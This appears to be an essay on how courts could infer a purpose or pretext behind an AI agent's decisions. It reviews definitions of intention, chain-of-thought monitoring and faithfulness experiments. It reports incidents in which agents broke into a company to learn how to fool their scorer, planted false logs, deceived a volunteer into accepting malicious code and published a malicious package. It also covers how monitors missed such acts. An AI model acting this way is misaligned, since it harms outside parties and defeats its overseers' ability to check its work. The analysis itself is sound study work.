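In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) show why a simple test for intention fails. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. Either death would be enough reason for him to plant the bomb, so he would do it even if it could not affect one of them. The test therefore implies that he intends to kill neither.

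Their solution is to consider outcomes together. They assume an agent with beliefs, expressed as probabilities over the situations it might be in, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action a is the average over those situations, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(s) · u(result of a in s)

Now take a set of outcomes O′ and hold them fixed at the values that a would give them, written O′ ← o′ₐ. The agent intends to affect an outcome by doing a if that outcome belongs to some set O′ for which

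EU(a) ≤ max { EU(a′, O′ ← o′ₐ) : a′ ∈ REF(a) }

and no smaller set within O′ meets the same condition. REF(a) is the reference set, meaning the alternatives with which the modeller compares a. In words, once the agent is sure of getting everything in O′, some alternative becomes at least as good, so it has no further motive for doing a. The requirement that the set be as small as possible keeps out side effects.

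A further condition for intending a particular result is that the agent thinks it possible and expects no other possible result to be better. This separates the result an agent wants from the one it gets. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, because the surgeon considers survival better.

In the middle row of the table, the landowner's parcel has 14 points and the parcel next door has 8. The parcel next door would have 13 if the developer were sure of its gain either way, 9 if the same drainage were guaranteed, and 14 if both were guaranteed. It matches the landowner's parcel only when both are guaranteed, so the agent intends both outcomes. The definition therefore gives the same result as *Feeney* and a different result from the but-for test, which cleared the authority in that row.

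In the top row, what the agent intends depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. The landowner's parcel has 11 points. If the alternative is the parcel next door, guaranteeing the developer's gain raises that parcel to 13, which is enough on its own, so the agent intends only to benefit the developer. If the alternative is to buy no land, it takes guarantees of both the developer's gain and drainage to reach 11, so the agent intends drainage as well. The landowner will ask why the agent chose this parcel over the next one, while the authority will explain why it needed land, and each can get a favourable answer from the same agent.

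Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. In another of their examples, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop before reaching five others. That person intended only the hit if the model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events, but intended the death if it treats them as one. Under the formula, a supplier's lawyer could likewise separate the transfer of the land from the developer's profit and argue that the agent intended only the transfer, because the transfer was what raised its score.

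A more serious objection is that the definition needs the agent's beliefs and utilities as inputs. Nobody can look these up for a language model, and the reward used in training is not a safe substitute.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues try to avoid that difficulty in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Their basic definition is close to the one above: an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good, provided it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

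They also correct a fault in the earlier account. Consider an algorithm that recommends videos and earns utility whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm but one it cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues get the opposite result by specifying the settings, or circumstances, in which the agent intends an outcome. They compare the agent's policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation, with an alternative π̂. The agent intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set Y, and the actual setting to a set of settings W, for which

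E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, Y ← Y_π in W]

and no smaller sets will do. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative when the outcomes in Y are guaranteed, in the settings W, to be what π would have made them.

Their second definition does without utilities. Let Γ(M) be the policy a system adopts in an environment M. The system behaviourally intends the outcomes in Y if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y ← Y_π in W)

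again for the smallest sets that meet the condition. An observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. For the land agent, that would mean telling it that the developer will get suitable land whatever it recommends, then checking whether it still picks the same parcel.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the program, the program still went on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not enough to explain its behaviour, although the coin had earned it reward in training. A version trained with coins in many places did go for the coin.

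The two definitions are guaranteed to agree only if the system always responds to changes in the best possible way and switches policy only for a strict gain. The paper questions how far this holds for language models, and one of its examples shows the risk. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the behavioural definition implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to harm relative to helpfulness. Telling the land agent about the developer could produce a misleading result in the same way, by making it more cautious about favouritism.

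The behavioural definition also covers many systems. A thermostat turns the heating off when someone else warms the room, so it would count as intending the room to be warm. A court that accepts the definition will therefore need some other ground for deciding which systems have purposes worth investigating.

### Purpose as the best explanation

A different approach, which philosophers call interpretationism, looks for a system's purpose in its behaviour rather than in a separate fact behind it. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its moves by supposing that it wants to win, because tracing its calculations would take far too long. Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance in his 1987 book of that name. He held that if describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals reliably predicts what it does, then it has those beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters.

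This would allow AI systems to have purposes without settling whether they are conscious. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law already works much the same way. Courts infer a defendant's intent from conduct, hold parties to a contract to what their words reasonably conveyed, and attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

They also tested whether an AI agent behaves as though it has a goal. They told it to build a working web server with login checks, then disrupted the job with missing software, refused permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods but never replaced its goal, even when it gave up. Courts treat that kind of persistence as a sign of purpose, but here the goal came from the instructions, and nobody suspected a second one. An agent that wanted the developer's parcel might be just as persistent in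 looking for drainage arguments.

Pretext is hard for interpretationism because a good pretext fits a system's record as well as its real purpose does. In the original CoinRun levels, a system that wanted the coin would have made the same moves as one that wanted to reach the end. If every parcel the land agent recommends both drains well and suits the developer, two purposes explain its record equally well, and an interpretationist seems to have no basis for calling one of them real. Dennett's defenders can fairly reply that the relevant pattern includes what the system would do in other circumstances, such as a level with the coin moved, but the answer then depends on experiments much like those of Ward and colleagues.

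Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how autonomous it is, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how sensitive the setting is. The last three are poor evidence of what the system was pursuing. For example, the fact that nobody can explain an agent's choice does not make it more likely that the agent favoured the developer. These three factors may still be good reasons for holding a company responsible.

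### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts should stop looking for intention in AI programs. They regard current programs as agents that create risks for other people but lack intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, a company could avoid it by replacing staff with software.

Ayres and Balkin suggest two remedies familiar from other areas of law. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they could hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard such as reasonable care, regardless of what those people intended. The law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind to protect human freedom. For example, a newspaper would print less if it risked damages for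 every honest mistake about a politician. Software has no such freedom, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

Gervais and Nay object that this underestimates how often the law already constructs intent from outward conduct. But Ayres and Balkin also allow courts to ascribe intentions when a legal rule requires intent, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems.

Their presumption causes more trouble in pretext cases, because treating every foreseeable result as intended removes the difference between acting "because of" a result and acting "in spite of" it. In the bottom row of the table, the agent predicts the developer's gain and gives it no weight, yet the presumption would treat that gain as intended. Nearly every public work benefits some private owner, so under the presumption an authority using AI could hardly buy land without appearing to favour someone.

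The objective standard suits the landowner better because she would not have to prove what went on inside the agent. She could argue that a careful supplier would never have trained a purchasing agent on a score that counted one developer's land, and she might recover damages. But that argument would not show that the drainage explanation was a pretext, and proof of pretext is what could stop the purchase in a court that follows *Kelo*.

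Ayres and Balkin's approach also assumes that legal duties fall only on people. *Law-Following AI* describes this as the law's traditional position and says that AI agents challenge it. If legislators placed duties directly on AI agents, courts would again need an account of what those agents intend.

### Whose purpose

Even with an agreed definition, a court would have to decide whose purpose to look for. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, warns that this problem could make the constitutional ban on intentional discrimination a "dead letter" for AI. The relevant intent might belong to the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who select the data and test the system, or the users. The companies and datasets involved may also change from one use to the next.

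In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have held legal rights, but always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, acts without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable person answerable for it.

In the land case, the purpose could belong to the agent, the supplier that trained it, the authority that deployed it, or the official who typed the instructions. The official is the easiest case. If he told the agent to find a drainage argument for the developer's parcel, the purpose was his and he used the agent to carry it out. Ayres and Balkin reason the same way about defamation. They would treat a person as acting with malice if that person designed a prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure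 regardless of their truth.

Suppose instead that the supplier chose the score as a favour to the developer and the authority knew nothing about it. Employment law has a rule for honest decision-makers who carry out someone else's plan. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a personnel manager dismissed a hospital technician after complaints from supervisors who resented his service in the army reserve. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable for the supervisors' motive even if the manager did not share it. Those supervisors were the hospital's employees, however, whereas the supplier is an outside company. The Harvard chapter reports that in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim on the theory that a supplier of hiring software had acted as its customers' agent, though the claim was against the supplier rather than the customers.

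The authority might also discover the pattern and keep using the agent. In 2015, Amazon found that a tool it had built to screen job applications, but had not used, marked down women's CVs. According to the Harvard chapter, if an employee noticed such a bias in a tool that was in use, that would not make it intentional discrimination under the Constitution. This follows from *Feeney*, which distinguishes knowing about an effect from wanting it. But *Feeney* also covers a decision-maker who reaffirms a policy because of its effects. An authority that learned of the agent's preference and kept the agent for that reason would have adopted the agent's purpose as its own.

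The last possibility is that nobody wanted to help the developer. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model predicts which borrowers will default. Race is not among the model's inputs, but the model learns that customers of certain shops and banks, or residents of certain districts, default more often. Where people shop, bank and live is closely associated with race, so the lender gets racially unequal results that no person intended. The paper concludes that the intent standard is "unworkable, if not incoherent" for the development or use of AI, and favors rules based on unequal effects. Such rules rest on statutes that the Trump administration has worked to narrow.

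Their conclusion seems too strong for the land case. They rely on the difficulty of inferring a person's intent from an opaque system, but people choose a training score and usually write it down. The supplier's emails about why it counted the developer's land could be much easier to interpret than the agent. If those emails show only that such land was easy to count, the landowner has no human purpose to cite and must rely on the agent's.

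### A purpose in one run and a disposition from training

One way an agent can favour the developer is by adopting that purpose during a single run. It might work out that the developer wants the parcel, that such land scores well, and that a drainage argument will get the recommendation approved. The agent could well write some of this down.

Alternatively, training may have left the agent with a disposition, a standing tendency to favour some kinds of parcel over others. Suppose the developer mostly buys large riverside plots with a single owner, and training repeatedly rewards the agent for recommending them. The agent learns to overestimate the flood risk on such plots. When it considers the landowner's parcel, it compares only flood risks, and its chain of thought discusses only drainage. That chain of thought might faithfully report everything the agent considered in that run, even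 though the developer had already influenced its weights during training.

Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 had goals from both its instructions and its training. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it steered the conversation that way until the user mentioned a banana. Such a goal comes from the instructions and lasts as long as the conversation. They also posed as someone having a heart attack who asked about taking aspirin. The model urged them to call for help and discussed aspirin only after they said an ambulance was on its way. No instruction had told it to get the user medical care, and Ward and colleagues attribute that goal to its training.

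The heart-attack goal changed the model's behaviour when the outcome was guaranteed, but the land agent's disposition might not have a similar effect. The land agent resembles the program that ran past the coin. Rewards for the coin had taught that program to run right, but it was no longer pursuing the coin. Even after learning that the developer has lost interest, the land agent may recommend the same parcel, because the plot is still large, riverside and in single ownership.

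The result of the but-for test therefore depends on what an investigator removes. If she removes the developer's interest from the files the agent reads and re-runs the decision, the recommendation stays the same and the agent appears innocent. This re-run tests only whether the facts in the files affected the decision. If she could remove the developer's land from the training score and retrain the agent, it might choose the parcel next door.

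Courts have sometimes looked for a law's purpose in the reasons it was adopted. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a provision of Alabama's 1901 constitution that took the vote from people convicted of certain minor offences. The officials applying it in the 1980s were following the text. The Court struck the provision down because the convention that wrote it had meant to disenfranchise black citizens and would not have adopted it otherwise. By analogy, a court could look for the purpose of the land agent's recommendations in the reasons its training score was chosen.

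That would work if the supplier had meant to help the developer. If the supplier chose the score for convenience, there is no motive like the convention's to find. The developer's land would still have influenced the recommendation, and the drainage explanation would still leave that out, but neither the agent nor anyone else would have given that explanation to hide another reason.

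## Why written reasoning looks like better evidence than courts usually have

If the land agent adopted the developer's purpose during a run, it may have written that purpose down. Courts rarely get such evidence. The prosecutors' notes in *Foster v. Chatman* came close, but they were fragments, and it was unclear who wrote some of them. A reasoning trace has a known author and covers the whole run.

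The case for giving an inspector access to it depends on five premises:

1. The agent writes its reasoning before it acts.
2. The written reasoning helps to produce the act.
3. The agent does not write it for the inspector.
4. The inspector can search all of it.
5. The inspector can obtain it.

If all five hold, a written remark that revealed the agent's real reason for choosing the parcel would be much stronger evidence than a skipped survey or a suspicious date, because the inspector could read the reason instead of inferring it from the circumstances. Two investigations in 2026 show what reading an agent's reasoning can achieve.

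### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task was to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

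According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, which is a natural inference from what they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion, based on what the agents wrote. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts containing the raw chains of thought.

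About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to generate the secret data without completing their tasks. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

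The table gives the reasons that an AI model found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
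| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so the top two rows don't show which mattered more. When the model picked one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR considered these two motives hard to separate in many cases and had no time to check the classifications closely. The counts also don't show whether an agent would have joined without its interest in the scorer, which is the but-for question.

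The evidence about what the agents knew is clearer. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it". In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. Someone who saw only the agents' actions could not have told whether they had misread their instructions or ignored them. A year earlier, METR (2025) used chains of thought in the same way and concluded that models that cheated in its tests knew users would not want them to.

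Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They mainly tried to deceive the scorer, a piece of software, by presenting an acceptable route to the secret data and concealing the one they had taken, which is close to giving it a pretext.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated its own tests after an alert on 28 July 2026. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code.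 When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the task it had set them. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which might explain why it went beyond what was permitted. But agents also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

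The institute was much less sure what the agents believed. It could not say when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and it described the evidence so far as "a mixed picture". Its finding about motive is therefore incomplete, because an agent that thinks the volunteer is a character in an exercise is still trying to complete its task but is not trying to deceive a real person.

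### Reasoning that comes after the decision

A set of incidents at Anthropic shows why an agent's own words may not establish what it believed. In one, Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the environment as a simulation.

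In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. After a longer inquiry, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The reasoning did come before the act, but the model settled on its plan at around action 70 of nearly 1,900 and published the package at around action 1,400. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. An inspector who read only the last few steps before publication would have found a model that seemed sure its actions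 didn't affect real systems.

The land agent could similarly settle on a parcel in its first ten steps and spend the next thousand collecting flood data. That reasoning would all come before the recommendation, and a court would have no reason to reject it as an explanation prepared for a lawsuit. Much of it could still be justification for a choice the agent had already made. The inspector has to find where the agent chose the parcel, which may be hard if the agent never said so.

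### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Korbak and colleagues give the main argument for thinking that written reasoning helps produce an agent's actions. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information passes only upward through the layers as the model produces a token. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in a row the model can take without writing. A longer sequence of steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's memory, much as paper does for someone multiplying two large numbers.

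The externalised reasoning property is the claim that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand this text by default. The need for working memory follows from the architecture. Readability is a habit that models acquire from training on human writing, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

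Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity, and they say that nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far is due to each. In the land case, comparing flood records for a hundred parcels and building an argument from them takes many steps, so the agent probably has to write them down. Preferring the developer's parcel may take a single step. The agent would then have to write out the full drainage argument, but the landowner would have to rely on its propensity to write down more than it needs to for any mention of the developer.

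The paper acknowledges that, even for a hard task, a chain of thought may contain only the innocent reasoning and leave out the incriminating part. When experimenters plant a hint to the answer in a question, models often use the hint without mentioning it.

One way to check whether the reasoning matters is to change it and see whether the action changes too. If it seldom does, the text may be mostly for show. Anthropic ran a related test on Mythos 5 by going back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and adding evidence that the target system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw.

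Only an explicit notice that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs. The notice's effect shows that the model's belief in a simulation had some influence on its actions. But the model's stated probability that the target was real made little difference to what it did, which is hard to reconcile with that belief being a sincere reason.

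Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Its reasoning correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it was a permitted target. When the researchers re-ran the scenario with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its stated assumption therefore seems to have influenced its conduct, while Mythos 5's professed belief had much less effect. Without the re-runs, a reader of the two transcripts would probably have had trouble seeing this difference.

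These experiments are limited because the edited transcripts could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and because each re-run began partway through, so the model may have been continuing a course it had already taken. Anthropic saw signs of this momentum. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

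### Writing without a reader in mind

An official who writes an email knows that a lawyer may one day read it. A reasoning model may have no comparable incentive to hide its reasons if its reward depends only on the outcome, because its reasoning then affects the reward only by leading to a better or worse answer. Korbak and colleagues therefore compare the chain of thought to activations, since both can contain things that training discourages in the final answer, including an intention to misbehave. They don't extend the comparison to an ordinary language model that a user asks to think step by step, because training has pushed everything such a model writes towards looking helpful and harmless.

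The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved as this account predicts. At least 20% of those in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. They seemed to have no interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read their plans there. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about anyone reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, but it could not rule out that they got the idea from the published description of ExploitGym.

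In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had planted false entries in the log of their actions, while their reasoning described the planting openly. An inspector might expect the log to be more reliable, because people usually trust a record of what someone did more than that person's account of why. The investigators found only false entries that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

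Questioning an agent afterwards loses some of this advantage, because the agent then writes for the questioner. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question promised that its operators would not read the reply. Anthropic does not consider this difference large, but it is still some reason to prefer what an agent wrote at the time, as courts prefer what officials wrote when they made a decision.

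Several changes could make chains of thought less candid or less readable, which is why Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile:

- Developers may reward reasoning that is short, tidy or inoffensive, which risks the kind of concealment that OpenAI saw in its coding agent.
- Training that rewards only good-looking answers may still affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.
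- Much more reinforcement learning could move the text away from readable English, since rewarding outcomes does nothing to keep it readable.
- New designs could let models carry out long reasoning in numbers without turning it into words.

A model might also infer that people read its reasoning and start tailoring it to them. An inspector therefore needs to know how the supplier trained the agent as well as what the agent wrote.

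Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability regularly and publish the results. *Monitoring Monitorability* attempts to measure it directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easier substitute, in which a general-purpose language model grades the text for legibility and coverage. Legibility is roughly whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is roughly whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer. An inspector could use these scores to notice that a model's reasoning was becoming unreadable. They would be less useful for detecting pretext, because a clear and complete drainage argument could score well on both even if it were a pretext.

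### Searching the whole record

The trace from one of the land agent's recommendations might take an expert a few days to read. But to show that the agent kept favouring the developer, the landowner would need more traces than any person could read.

Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. METR left most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst did not make clear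 that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the AI analysts were lying, but doubted that they would have noticed any lies.

Anthropic had similar difficulties. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that included a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring only to the extent that the scan and Claude could recognise what they were looking for.

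The company also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that read the chain of thought after a run caught all but the Mythos 5 case, where the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A monitor looking for favouritism could make the same mistake with the land agent if it treated a long discussion of drainage as the reason for the choice. It would work better if it compared that discussion with the flood records and the parcels the agent rejected, as courts already do with similar evidence.

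### When the supplier holds the record

If the authority holds the full reasoning only in encrypted form, a court order against the authority alone will not give the landowner text she can search. She would need it from the supplier, whose training score is part of what she suspects. The authority's summary might also soften what it reports, as METR's AI analyst did.

Outsiders who see raw reasoning usually depend on an agreement with the company that holds it. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, and the two agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and attested that it had not redacted them, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to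 thirty, so the public has to rely on paraphrases for some of the evidence.

OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it more data, and METR praised the company's openness. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. A court-appointed expert would not need the supplier's goodwill in the same way.

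Anthropic has voluntarily published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the "motives" behind the most serious ones.

Even a complete transcript may not be enough. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the Hugging Face agents and barred its own researchers from using it, so METR could not re-run that model with altered evidence. Anthropic's re-runs cast doubt on Mythos 5's stated belief. The landowner should therefore ask the court to make the supplier preserve the model that chose her parcel, along with the files it read and the text it wrote.

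## Reasoning that justifies a decision instead of producing it

Suppose the court obtains the whole trace, and the land agent's reasoning discusses only drainage. The chain of thought is faithful if drainage led the agent to choose the parcel. If the developer's interest did, the landowner still has to find out why the chain of thought is unfaithful.

The agent may have omitted a reason. In that case, it compared flood records, but the developer's interest tipped the balance and the agent never wrote that down. Or it may have rationalised, meaning it composed reasoning to justify a conclusion fixed on other grounds. In that case, a learned preference for the developer's land settled the choice at the start, and the agent then invented a drainage argument that played no part in it. Or the agent may have lied, by working out that the developer's interest decided the matter and presenting drainage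 as the reason so that reviewers would not notice.

Only the lie is a pretext in the full sense, because an agent that omits a reason or rationalises may not be concealing anything. But the landowner reads much the same drainage argument in all three cases, and it misleads her each time. Faithfulness experiments are good at showing that a reason is missing from the text, but they seldom show whether the model omitted it, rationalised or lied.

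### The hint experiment

Nobody can look up a model's operative reason and compare it with what the model wrote, so researchers plant a reason of their own:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. They check whether the model has switched to that option. If it has, the hint probably caused the switch.
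4. They read the chain of thought from the second run to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Comparing the two runs amounts to a but-for test, since the model answered differently without the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the positions of the answers formed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention these influences. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this ruled out the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer, since something in the question was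 affecting the answer by another route.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tried six kinds of hint on questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases when it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Young adds that the unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the landowner should not assume that a long drainage argument is candid.

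In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but according to Young, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Exame reports that they often wrote false justifications for the wrong option instead. The land agent's situation is similar, because its score also rewards a choice that it then has to defend on other grounds.

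A false justification could be a rationalisation or a lie, and these results don't show which. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions reasoning models that denied seeing hints in a question while demonstrably using them. A person who did that knowingly would be lying, but a model may be unable to tell reliably what influenced its answer, in which case its denial is false but not dishonest.

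### Later experiments and what they count

Young ran the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions each. A written hint changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a weak predictor of the rate, while the kind of hint made a large difference.

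| What the hint told the model | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

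The models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules and least often acknowledged social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, the land agent would be more likely to mention the developer's interest if it treated that interest as improper than if it treated it as an ordinary client request. In the second case, the landowner might find no trace of the favouritism because the agent had not recognised it as such.

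The percentages also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young thinks that his hints were more explicit, that the version of R1 he used may have changed, and that the AI model he used as a judge counted more responses as acknowledgements.

His two scoring methods also gave different results. For the professor hint, a method that began with a keyword search found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases. The judge, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, found them in 53.9%. Models often seem to have named the professor and then argued as if his opinion had made no difference. An inspector who searched the land agent's trace for the developer's name could therefore find it in a passage dismissing the developer's wishes and wrongly conclude that they had no effect.

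The widest gap in Young's results is between the chain of thought and the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but he asked the models only to choose an option, so some may have had no reason to explain their answers.

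The land agent writes the authority a page of supporting argument. If its chain of thought relies on the developer's interest and the page omits that interest, the agent has written down the real reason and then given the authority a different one. That is much closer to pretext than a case where the developer never appears in the chain of thought.

More recent models still have this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested leading models with nudges that changed their behaviour, then asked a monitor to detect the change from their reasoning. The monitor caught only 12% of the changes in one setting but most of them in an open-ended coding task. A system prompt that the paper labels "ack-and-dismiss" cut detection for Anthropic's Sonnet on the coding task from 74% to 22%, but barely affected detection for the Chinese model GLM.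 A court therefore could not use a single faithfulness rate to decide how far to trust a particular agent on a particular job.

### Rationalisation without a planted hint

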